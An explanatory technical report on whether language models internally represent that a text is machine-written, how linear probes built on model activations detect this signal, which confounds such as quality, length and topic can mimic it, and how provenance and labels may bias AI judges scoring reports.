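# Testing whether a language model detects machine-written text internally, and whether that detection drives its judgments

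## What does it mean for a model to carry a signal that text is machine-written?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text piece by piece. To do this, it converts its input into long lists of numbers. These lists often differ between text written by a person and text produced by a language model, which this report calls machine-written and many papers call "synthetic". Such a difference is a provenance signal. Simple statistical tools can find the signal, but finding it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

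A signal that text is machine-written matters because people increasingly use models to judge writing. In 2026, leading economics journals began running submissions through Refine.ink, an automated tool for technical quality checks, as Popov (2026) notes in *Same Text, Different Filename*. If a judge (a model asked to score or compare texts) lowers a report's score because a machine wrote it, the score no longer measures quality alone.

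Consider a hypothetical company that wants a grader for technical reports, that is, a model trained to reproduce expert judgments of quality. It needs 500 sound reports and 500 flawed ones. The archive is full of sound reports by human experts, but flawed ones are scarce, so the company has a language model write most of them. The training set comes out like this:

| | Human-written | Machine-written |
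|---|---|---|
| Sound | 450 | 50 |
| Flawed | 50 | 450 |

A rule could ignore quality and label every machine-written report flawed and every human-written report sound. It would correctly label 450 flawed reports and 450 sound ones, or 90% of the 1,000 reports. Its 100 errors would be the 50 flawed human-written reports, which it labels sound, and the 50 sound machine-written reports, which it labels flawed.

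In a set where source and quality are independent, say with 250 reports in each of the four combinations, the same rule gets 500 out of 1,000 right, which is no better than chance. The rule is right half the time whatever the mix of human and machine text, as long as half the reports from each source are flawed.

A grader that had learned to recognise real flaws, and marked 90% of reports correctly whatever their source, would also score 90% on the first set, but it would score the same on the second. We therefore can't distinguish the two graders by their training scores. A real grader could also combine the two approaches, judging quality when the flaw is obvious and relying on the source when it isn't. To find out which kind the company has built, it helps to know what a model computes between reading a report and marking it.

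### Inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, and the model's answer comes from the activation of the last token. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a report and then asks whether it is sound, information about the report can therefore reach the verdict only through the tokens that follow the report.

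The layers communicate through what researchers call the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update for layer ℓ in this form (leaving out a rescaling step):

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the stream after the previous layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and h′ₗ is the stream after attention's output is added. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, then processes h′ₗ. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information that an early layer adds about a text's style can still be there thirty layers later, whether or not any later layer uses it.

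An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in 4,000-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space, and the projection of an activation onto it, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the activation lies along it. If activations from machine-written reports tend to lie further along some direction than those from human-written ones, that direction carries a provenance signal. The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

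A linear classifier uses a projection to choose between two labels. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w a direction and b an offset, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula on the hidden state of a sentence's last token to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same kind of classifier can be trained with the labels "human" and "machine" to predict whether a text is human- or machine-written. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe when they fit it to the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed.

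Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Many detectors use the fact that machine-written text is unusually likely under a reference model, as Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SynthSentry*. A model computes these probabilities anyway, so its activations could differ between human and machine text just because one is more predictable, even if nothing in the network represents authorship. Human-written text can also be predictable. Contracts and clinical notes, for example, are repetitive, which is why Myakala and colleagues check separately for false alarms on legal, clinical and source-code text.

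### Presence, report and use

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that the model's activations differ between machine-written and human-written text. The second is that the model can identify machine-written text when asked. The third is that the difference in activations changes the model's judgment of something else, here the quality of a report.

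Presence is the easiest to establish. It takes a probe that separates human-written from machine-written texts outside its training data, preferably on new topics. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the two kinds of text are linearly separable and that 10 to 100 training examples are enough for its probes.

Testing whether a model can report the signal requires asking it and scoring its answers, but raw accuracy misleads. A model that always answers "human" is right on half of a balanced set without telling any two texts apart. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models whether they had written a given piece of code. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 items, while Grok and Gemini said yes to between 58% and 97% of items, depending on the benchmark. Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rates on its own code and on other code,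 so chance is 50%. Despite the differences in how often the models said yes, it stayed between 49.4% and 58.2% for every model tested.

A model can carry a signal that text is machine-written without reporting it, and Laubrock's experiments are the clearest case. He tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with versions that had gone through post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by models. He measured detection with d′, a score from signal detection theory that is 0 at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the news and 3.70 on the summaries. A d′ of 1.35 means that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher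 "machine" score than a randomly chosen human-written one about 83% of the time.

The models' own answers were mostly near chance and often below it. When asked about the newspaper segments in its usual chat format, the post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.30, meaning its preference for "AI" was stronger for the machine-written text in only about 18% of pairs. A general reluctance to say "AI" cannot explain this, because it would lower the preference for all texts equally without changing their order.

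These results come from small models and German texts, and the corpora are not public. A pilot with larger commercial models gave milder results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI, respectively, under any prompt wording. But Opus 4.6's confidence ratings put the messages in the right order in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. So Opus 4.6 does seem to have had the information when it answered, but to have applied far too high a threshold for saying "AI".

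For a grader, the claim that matters is that the model uses the signal, and this claim requires the most evidence. The verdict has to change when the signal changes and the quality stays the same. One can start by comparing verdicts on human-written and machine-written texts of equal quality. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) comes close to this. Human markers gave human-written and machine-written physics essays almost the same average, 66.2 and 66.4, while AI markers gave the machine-written essays lower marks in nearly all conditions. Something correlated with source affected the AI markers' scores, but the scores alone can't show whether it was a provenance signal or some other trait of the essays that only the AI markers penalised. Telling these apart requires intervening on the model's activations and checking whether the verdict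 changes, because a probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. If a model's verdict depends on whether a text is machine-written, its activations must differ somewhere between machine-written and human-written text, because the text can affect the verdict only through them. A linear probe may still be unable to read that difference, and the model may be unable to report it. The hypothetical grader could consistently give failing grades to machine-written reports and still do no better than chance when asked who wrote them, so asking it is a poor way to audit whether authorship affects its grades.

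Laubrock tested how readily training can tie an existing signal to an answer by fine-tuning a base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of German news articles. The model's answers improved on the newspaper segments and the textbook summaries. On the chat messages, however, it tended to call human text machine-written and machine text human-written (d′ of −0.58), although a probe could still distinguish the two with a d′ of 1.32. Some of the traits that mark machine-written news also mark human-written chats. Across the 300 chats, the answers tracked the scores of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news in the original, untuned model, with a rank correlation of .68, against .04 when the training labels were random. So about two thousand labels were enough to make the model's answers follow a signal it already carried, even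 on text where that signal was misleading. The hypothetical company's labels concern quality and agree with source only nine times in ten, so the effect may differ in size there, but training could still tie the model's answers to the signal in the same way.

### Written by any model, by this model, or labelled as such

"Machine-written" also covers different facts about a text, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

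The broadest fact such a signal could carry is that some language model wrote the text, no matter which. The classifier in Armstrong's *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) identified the right generator for 98.7% of original passages, but for only 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in another style. Detection of generated text stayed close to perfect throughout, at least against the human texts he compared. A signal that some model wrote the text may thus survive edits that remove the evidence of which model it was.

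A model may also carry a narrower signal, that it wrote the text itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, their own and each other's, and measured the entropy of their predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Each model was more confident on its own text than on any other model's. The effect was roughly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it. Models could also say when somebody else had put words into their turn of the conversation, but this ability used a different mechanism, so here too, carrying a signal is separate from being able to report it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found a similar gap. Of 25 models, 13 carried an internal mark for their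 own material, but only seven recognised their own messages when asked. All seven were among the 13, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand.

A text can also carry a label, which is a statement, true or false, that a model wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the source by removing the prose. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and the same ten models then judged the selections on a seven-point scale. The tag "your own selection" raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points over the tag "another language model", depending on the criterion. Who had actually made the selection made little difference. The averages for the two actual sources were 4.92 and 4.91 under the first tag, and 4.50 and 4.48 under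 the second. Lists of plot elements are very different from expert reports, but the results show that a label can affect judgments without any cues from writing style.

With ordinary prose and weaker labels, the shifts are smaller and less consistent. Popov gave three AI judges four documents he had written and changed only the filename. Compared with a neutral or human filename, one such as "Document_from_Claude" lowered the average score out of ten by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Labels also affected human readers in *The human-authorship halo* (2025). When comparing literary passages, they chose the machine-written one 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. AI evaluators showed the same kind of bias.

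A label effect isn't evidence of detection, since the judge only has to read the label. It is also much easier to remove than an effect of style, because one can delete a label such as a filename. The hypothetical company's reports carry no labels (provided nobody left the generator's name in a file header), so the company is worried about text written by any model. But if a single model wrote all 500 machine-written reports, the grader may have learned that model's habits rather than features of machine-written text in general, and the source rule might miss reports from a different model. If the company built its grader from the same model that wrote those reports, the grader may also carry a signal for its own writing.

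## How is a probe for machine-written text built, and how accurate is it?

The hypothetical company would start with a linear probe to find out whether its grader's activations contain information about a text's source. It would collect texts whose source is certain, run them through the frozen model, save some of the activations and fit a linear classifier to predict the source. The classifier could then score new texts. Several research groups have built such probes since 2025, mostly to improve detection of AI text rather than to find out what the model does with the information.

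### From labelled texts to a score

Half the texts should be human-written and half machine-written, and the two halves should match in topic and genre. Otherwise the probe may learn to distinguish topics instead of sources. Its accuracy must be measured on texts held out of training, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred training examples can nearly always fit those examples perfectly, even when the labels are random.

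Each activation in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers. Most of these studies use some version of this model. It has 32 layers, so a 300-token report yields about 39 million numbers, and researchers have to choose which to use. The last token is a natural choice because its activation can draw on the whole text, but researchers can also average over all the tokens. They can test each layer in turn and keep the best, or combine layers.

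The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns w·h + b, with h again the activation, into the probability p that a machine wrote the text:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability p is 0.5 when w·h + b is 0 and 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the probe gives the correct label. Most implementations add a penalty, λ‖w‖², to discourage large weights, which limits how much the probe can rely on quirks of a few texts.

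One can score a new text without the probability by computing the projection h·v, where v = w/‖w‖ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. A higher score means the text is more likely to be machine-written, according to the probe. A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a false accusation would do.

Most papers report accuracy as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of machine-written texts caught against the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged at each threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random scoring gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and an "AUC point" is 0.01. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it can overstate how well a detector works when false alarms must be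 very rare.

### Two fits, two directions

A researcher can also find a direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the model's average activation on human-written text from its average activation on machine-written text. This difference in means often points in a different direction from the logistic regression weights, because it ignores how much the activations vary within each class.

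Suppose each activation had just two numbers, which within each class were independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. Suppose also that machine-written texts averaged 2 higher than human-written texts on both. The difference in means weights the two numbers equally, so noise from the first obscures much of the signal, and the AUC is about 0.75. The best linear fit gives the second number 16 times the weight of the first, which raises the AUC to about 0.93. The two directions are 41 degrees apart.

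Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction explicitly. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for machine and human text, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Logistic regression doesn't compute Σ, but with enough data it finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

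*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) compared ways of finding the direction, using DetectRL, a benchmark of paper abstracts, news, stories and reviews. It trained on one kind of text and tested on another, which gives 12 combinations. Besides logistic regression and the difference in means, it tried principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired machine and human activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most.

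| How the direction was found | Average AUC on unfamiliar text types | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.925 | 0.818 |
| Difference in means | 0.863 | 0.719 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.781 | 0.508 |

Logistic regression doesn't always score higher than the difference in means. When both were trained on stories and tested on news, the difference in means scored 0.903 and logistic regression scored 0.818. Logistic regression fits its weights to the noise in one kind of text, and those weights may be wrong for another. The difference in means uses only plain averages, so it is less prone to this error.

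### The broadest test so far

The study with the widest coverage is *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, by Gerrit Quaremba and colleagues. They first plotted Llama 3 8B's last-token activations for Wikipedia text along the two directions of greatest variation. The human and machine texts overlapped in the first layer, but from about layer 6 up to the final layers, a straight line could separate most of them. Small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than a linear classifier, and more complex networks did worse still. This doesn't prove that the true boundary is straight, because flexible classifiers overfit more easily.

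Quaremba and colleagues then used PCA to compress each layer's 4,096 numbers to 100, or 2.4% of the original, and built two probes. The layer-averaged probe fits a separate logistic regression at each layer and averages the projections:

s(x) = (1/L) Σₗ hₗ·vₗ

where L is the number of layers. The concatenated probe instead joins the 100 numbers from all 32 layers into one list of 3,200 and fits a single logistic regression to it. The compression mainly saves memory and computing time. Without it, the AUC of the layer-averaged probe changed by at most 0.016.

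They tested the probes on four benchmarks, each divided into four subsets, which makes 16 settings. Each setting had 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, evenly split between human and machine. Sixteen existing detectors served as baselines, ranging from simple likelihood scores to RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers retrained in full as a classifier. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they trained on one subset and tested on the other three in the same benchmark. The results for the layer-averaged probe were:

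| Benchmark | What differs between subsets | AUC, same subset | AUC, unfamiliar subset | Gain over best trained baseline on unfamiliar data, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Type of text | 1.000 | 0.944–0.990 | 0.4–7.5 |
| MultiSocial (social media) | Language | 0.921–0.957 | 0.870–0.932 | 4.0–5.1 |
| RAID | Generating model | 0.971–0.995 | 0.927–0.991 | 1.5–3.2 |
| TSM-Bench (Wikipedia) | Writing task | 0.896–0.978 | 0.809–0.951 | 7.2–11.9 |

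The abstract reports a gain of 11 AUC points on unfamiliar data, which is near the top of the range, and the average over the 16 settings is 5.7. The comparison on unfamiliar data also leaves out detectors that need no training, such as Binoculars, which compares two models' predictions. Binoculars had scored 0.931 on text from Cohere's model, slightly above the 0.927 of a probe trained on other generators' text, but the probe was well ahead in most other settings.

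The hardest task was detecting a machine's continuation of a human-written paragraph. The layer-averaged probe scored 0.942 when it had trained on this task, nearly 19 points above the best baseline, and 0.809 when it hadn't.

The claim that 10 to 100 training examples are enough comes from tests on one subset of each benchmark. Quaremba and colleagues also give the number as 3.3% to 6.7% of the training data, or 50 to 100 texts, so it may be safer to plan for the upper end. The PCA step in the first version of the experiment still used all 1,500 training texts, but repeating the experiment without PCA gave nearly the same result. A company could therefore probe its grader with a few dozen human-written reports and a few dozen machine-written ones.

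The choice of layer and token affected the probe's performance on TSM-Bench. Using only the first layer reduced AUC to between 0.54 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Using only the last layer lowered AUC by 0.04 to 0.08, and averaging over tokens instead of taking the last one lowered it by 0.02 to 0.16. Model size made less difference. AUC was at most 0.034 lower with Llama's 1-billion-parameter version than with the 8-billion one. The probe did worse on very short texts. On paper abstracts, AUC was 0.85 with 25 characters and 0.97 with 125.

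### What the activations look like

The same study compares how the activations of human and machine texts spread out. One measure is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared size that lies along direction i. Entropy is 0 if the total lies along one direction and log k if it is split equally among k directions. Another measure is intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

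Machine-written text had lower entropy and lower intrinsic dimension than human-written text across many kinds of text, although the gap was sometimes smaller where a dataset mixed several generators or included edits meant to fool detectors. Quaremba and colleagues suggest that these differences plausibly explain why a linear probe works. They can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of text must also form clouds of points with different centres. If a flat, narrow cloud sat in the middle of a broad, round one, it would have lower entropy and dimension, but no flat boundary could separate the two.

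A text's position along the probe's direction also reflects how much a model has edited it. The researchers used 800 human-written texts that language models had polished, with 200 at each of four levels from "extremely minor" to "major". More heavily edited texts had activations closer to the machine end, even though the probe was trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". The correlation was strong for the layer-averaged probe and moderate for the concatenated one. If the company's experts had polished some of their reports with an AI assistant, those reports would probably fall between the two groups.

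A shared direction might explain why the probes transfer so well. At layer 16, probes from the same benchmark had very similar directions, and probes from different benchmarks had moderately similar ones. But Quaremba and colleagues say they haven't established a universal direction for machine-written text, because many other properties could vary along with the source. They also leave open whether the direction has any causal effect.

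### Other detectors that read activations

In *RepreGuard* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues built a detector that needed less fitting. They ran 512 pairs of human and machine texts through a frozen model, subtracted the activations within each pair and used PCA to find the main direction of the differences at each layer. A text's score is its average projection over all tokens and layers. Across familiar and unfamiliar generators, the AUC averaged 0.949, about 6 points above Binoculars and 11 above a RoBERTa classifier.

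In the tests by Quaremba and colleagues, RepreGuard did far worse on unfamiliar data, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Part of the gap may come from harder tests, which changed the language, the task and the type of text as well as the generator. Every figure they give for RepreGuard on familiar data is also a multiple of 0.002, as would happen if they scored yes-or-no verdicts on 500 texts instead of ranking the raw scores. If so, a badly placed threshold would have lowered RepreGuard's results even where it ranked the texts well.

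SV-Detect instead averages each layer's activations over all tokens, measures the cosine similarity between that average and the layer's direction, and gives the similarities, one per layer, to a second logistic regression. With GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small model from 2021, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got AUCs of at least 0.998 on DetectRL when the training and test texts came from the same source. On another benchmark, whose training data includes text from 27 generators, the AUC fell from 0.975 on development texts to 0.866 on the official test. With the larger Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.984 to 0.938, and about 84% of the verdicts were correct. That is slightly better than the best entries in the benchmark's public contest, at about 83%, but much less impressive than the DetectRL results suggest. DetectRL is also dated, since its machine text comes from GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

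Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also passed their directions through the model's output layer to see which words they favour. In all four models they tried, the machine side included "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors", while the human side had more casual words, such as "anyway" and "basically". A classifier that used only countable features of style, such as dashes and stock phrases, reached 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL. These features therefore capture a good part of the signal, and the rest may still be features of style that their list didn't include.

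Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, change the activations before reading them. They add the same vector u to every token's activation at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and let the later layers process the result. They then average activations from the last layers and the end of the text, scale the average to length 1, and score it:

S(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀)·f(x)

Here f(x) is the scaled average, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the typical directions for machine and human text. Training adjusts u to push the two classes apart. Adding the same vector to both classes helps because the later layers are nonlinear and can transform the two shifted inputs differently. If the rest of the computation were linear, both classes would move by the same amount and be no further apart.

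When Liang and Li trained Steer-to-Detect on ChatGPT's text and tested it on Claude's, it had an AUC of 0.983 and caught 83% of the machine-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. RepreGuard had almost the same AUC and caught 79%. When a language model polished the texts first, Steer-to-Detect's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.821, and the share it caught at 1% false alarms fell much further, from 97% to 24%.

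Liang and Li set the threshold on a separate sample of n human-written texts and prove a bound on the false-alarm rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n of the target. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.4 percentage points, so a detector with a target of 1% could wrongly flag about 5% of human-written texts and still meet the guarantee.

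Their results also depend heavily on which model processes the text. The AUC was 0.996 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.82 with GPT-Neo 2.7B and 0.69 with Mistral 7B. SV-Detect gets nearly perfect results on DetectRL using GPT-Neo, so a weak result from one probe doesn't show that a model lacks the signal, since the probe may just extract it poorly.

### A model's own text

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, studied the narrower case of a model reading its own writing. They had four models summarize 8,192 BBC news items in one or two sentences each and compared these summaries with the human-written ones. They averaged the activations at a middle layer and classified them with linear discriminant analysis. The classifier's AUC without access to the prompt ranged from 0.986 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.9999 for Ministral 3 8B.

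Perplexity did almost as well as the probe when the model could see the prompt, with AUCs of at least 0.97. Without the prompt, its AUCs were between 0.32 and 0.52, which is about chance or worse. The activations must therefore contain information that the text's average predictability does not capture.

The term "self-recognition" overstates this result, however. The probe only had to separate a model's summaries from human ones. The test included no summaries by other models, so a probe that detected machine-written text in general could have scored just as well.

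In a second experiment, Ardoin and colleagues gave a model an artificial signature by adding a random vector to its activations at a middle layer while it wrote. Only 0.3% of the vector's entries were non-zero, or about 12 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. They did this to two copies of the same model, using a different vector for each, then trained a small neural network to tell from the activations which copy had written a text. The network was almost always right with Llama 3.1 8B. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, its F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms into one number, was about 0.85.

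### Steering that improves a detector

None of the three papers that use the word "steering" tests what drives a model's judgments. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva measure how closely each text aligns with directions they call steering vectors, but never add these to the model's activations. Liang and Li add a vector, but they choose it to help a classifier and look only at the classifier's score. Ardoin and colleagues add theirs while the model writes, to leave a mark they can find later.

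The vector in Steer-to-Detect could help the company spot machine-written reports without telling it anything about why its grader had failed one.

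## Is the probe detecting the source of the text or something that goes with it?

Suppose the company fits a probe to its own 1,000 reports, using each report's source as the label, and the probe gets 90% of held-out reports right. A probe that responded only to quality would do equally well, so this result isn't good evidence of a provenance signal. The quality probe would label every flawed report machine-written and every sound one human-written, which is correct for the 900 reports where source and quality agree. Testing on held-out reports doesn't rule this out, because they come from the same archive and have the same mix of source and quality.

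Quality is a confound here because it varies with source and can be mistaken for it. A probe will pick up any difference that separates the two sets of texts, whatever the researcher calls them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who use labelled data to find a concept are prone to confirmation bias and may assume too readily that the probe has captured the one they had in mind.

### What else can differ

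Each of these differences could give the company's probe a high score without any general signal of machine authorship:

| Confound | How it could arise in the company's data |
|---|---|
| Length | The prompt asked for 500 words, while the experts' reports vary widely |
| Topic | The model wrote mostly about pumps and the experts mostly about bridges |
| Formatting | The model used bold headings, and the archive stored the experts' reports as plain text |
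| Fluency | The experts' reports contain typos and the model's don't |
| Quality | Most of the flawed reports come from the model |
| Prompt template | Every machine-written report opens by restating the prompt |
| Generator | One model wrote all 500 reports and has its own favourite phrases |

Real datasets have these problems too. In Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's style classifier, leftovers from prompt templates were among the features with the largest weights. These identify machine-written text in that dataset, but anyone can delete them.

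Research on leaked test questions shows how much a confound can raise a probe's score. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses an earlier probe meant to distinguish texts a model had trained on from texts it hadn't. The probe reached an AUC of 0.698 on a benchmark where the two groups came from different periods. Other researchers had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could also score well on that benchmark, because topics and style change over time. When both groups came from the same dataset, the probe's AUC was only 0.540 and 0.519. The models also differed, so the difference in dates may not explain the whole drop.

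A probe can also depend on a few surface cues. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back through the model and found that two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to strong expletives and slurs, so the probe would presumably struggle with a politely worded threat. Text quality is also a realistic confound, since *Activations as Features* (2025) uses probes on activations to score essays.

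### Separating source from quality

The most direct remedy is a 2×2 design, which crosses source with quality and puts the same number of reports in each of the four cells. A report's quality then gives no information about its source. The table shows how often three imaginary probes would label reports "machine" in each cell, and how accurate they would be on the company's original mix and with equal numbers in each cell.

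| Probe responds to | Human, sound | Human, flawed | Machine, sound | Machine, flawed | Accuracy, company's mix | Accuracy, equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 87% | 75% |

The company should record the average probe score in each cell as well as the yes-or-no answers. The effect of source is the difference between machine and human reports, averaged over sound and flawed reports. For the third probe it is 50 percentage points. The effect of quality is the difference between flawed and sound reports, averaged over the two sources. For the same probe it is 30 points. The company should also calculate the AUC for source separately among sound reports and among flawed reports. A probe that responded only to quality would have an AUC of about 0.5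 in both groups.

With 50 reports in its smallest cells, the company can build a balanced set of 200. It could train a probe on half and test it on the rest, which leaves 25 test reports per cell. An AUC comparing 25 human-written reports with 25 machine-written ones has a standard error of about 0.08 at chance level, so the test could easily distinguish an AUC of 0.8 from chance, but not one of 0.6. With 250 test reports per cell, the standard error would be about 0.026.

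Even when the cells are equal, the flaws may differ between sources. A model asked for a flawed report might make an obvious arithmetic mistake, while an expert's real mistake might be a subtle wrong assumption. Experts who don't know the source should therefore rate how serious each flaw is, and the company should match reports on those ratings.

The same logic applies to probes for other properties. *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a LessWrong post, points out that a probe for a model's preferences might just recognise maths problems, if the model prefers them. Changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks can separate the two explanations, because a probe that only recognises the type of task should then fail to predict the model's preferences.

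### Why the two directions can look alike

Researchers can also fit one direction for source and another for quality, then measure the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. But this comparison would be badly misleading on the company's original data.

Suppose that machine authorship shifts the average activation by a vector s, and that a flaw shifts it by a vector q. Nine in ten machine-written reports are flawed, against one in ten human-written ones, so the difference in means for source is

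(s + 0.9q) − 0.1q = s + 0.8q

By the same reasoning, the difference in means for quality is q + 0.8s. If s and q are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two estimates is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98, so the estimates are nearly parallel. With equal cells, the unwanted terms cancel and the cosine is 0.

Logistic regression is partly protected against this, because relying on quality lowers its accuracy on the 100 reports where quality would predict the wrong source. But 100 reports may be too few for it to separate source from quality fully, so it's still better to fit both directions on balanced data.

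Even then, the company would need baselines to interpret the cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, but noise in the data also keeps two estimates of the same direction from reaching a cosine of 1. To measure that effect, the company could fit the source direction twice, on separate halves of the reports. If those two estimates had a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 between the source and quality directions would suggest that source and quality overlap a lot.

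### Matching texts and changing the test set

To control for topic, the company could build matched pairs by having a model rewrite each expert's report with the same findings and length, then compare the two versions. On MIRAGE, a benchmark that includes machine-polished and machine-rewritten versions of human text, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got AUCs of about 0.95 for both kinds of edit and 0.99 for text generated entirely by a model. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain most of the signal there.

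A rewrite can still change fluency or repair a flaw, so experts would need to mark the new version too. The company could also have experts rewrite machine-written reports, but those would have mixed authorship and might score somewhere in between.

Length is easier to control for, because researchers can cut every text to the same number of characters. Quaremba and colleagues did this with paper abstracts to find out how much text their probe needs. The layer-averaged probe had an AUC of 0.997 at 400 characters, so differences in total length can't explain its success on that dataset.

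Testing on a new domain shows whether the probe depends on the topics or conventions of its training texts, and testing on a new generator shows whether it depends on one model's habits. For the second test, the company has to keep everything the new generator wrote out of the training set. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows the risk of a random split. It used probes to identify the secret word that each of several fine-tuned models concealed. Activations from the same model could appear in both the training and test sets, so the probes may partly have recognised the individual models, as the paper acknowledges.

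Probes for machine-written text do reasonably well on this kind of test. In one experiment, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva fitted their directions to 800 pairs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, polished or rewritten the machine text. They then tested the detector on DetectRL, where its AUC was above 0.86 for each of the four generators, including three that weren't used in the training pairs. A quirk of GPT-3.5 can't explain that result, but a trait that all four generators share, such as fluent, tidy prose, still could. Testing on more assistants wouldn't rule this out, because most of them write that way too.

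### Comparing with classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels without access to the model's activations. The simplest is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. If this classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computes anything beyond vocabulary.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that used counts of words and word pairs, and found that which did better depended on the property. On jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), the text classifier had an AUC of 0.981, against 0.932 for the probe on one model and 0.669 on another. On sentiment, both probes scored about 0.97 and the text classifier 0.834, since word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. The researchers had transferred the probes to these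 models without any new labels, which put the probes at a disadvantage.

A stronger design tests the probe on text from unseen generators and compares it with a text-only baseline. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (ICLR 2026) used 903 machine-written prompts that ask for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes areas. Each prompt mentions demographic information, either as an administrative detail or as subtly relevant to the decision. The probes had to tell these two cases apart in prompts from a generator they hadn't trained on. Their AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a bag-of-words baseline and 0.71 to 0.72 for baselines using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a sentence's meaning.

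Language models wrote all the prompts in this study, so it isn't evidence about provenance. But it is a good example of a comparison, and it shows why the choice of baseline matters. With embeddings as the only baseline, the probe's lead would have been about 21 points instead of 11. A stronger text classifier might have reduced the lead further.

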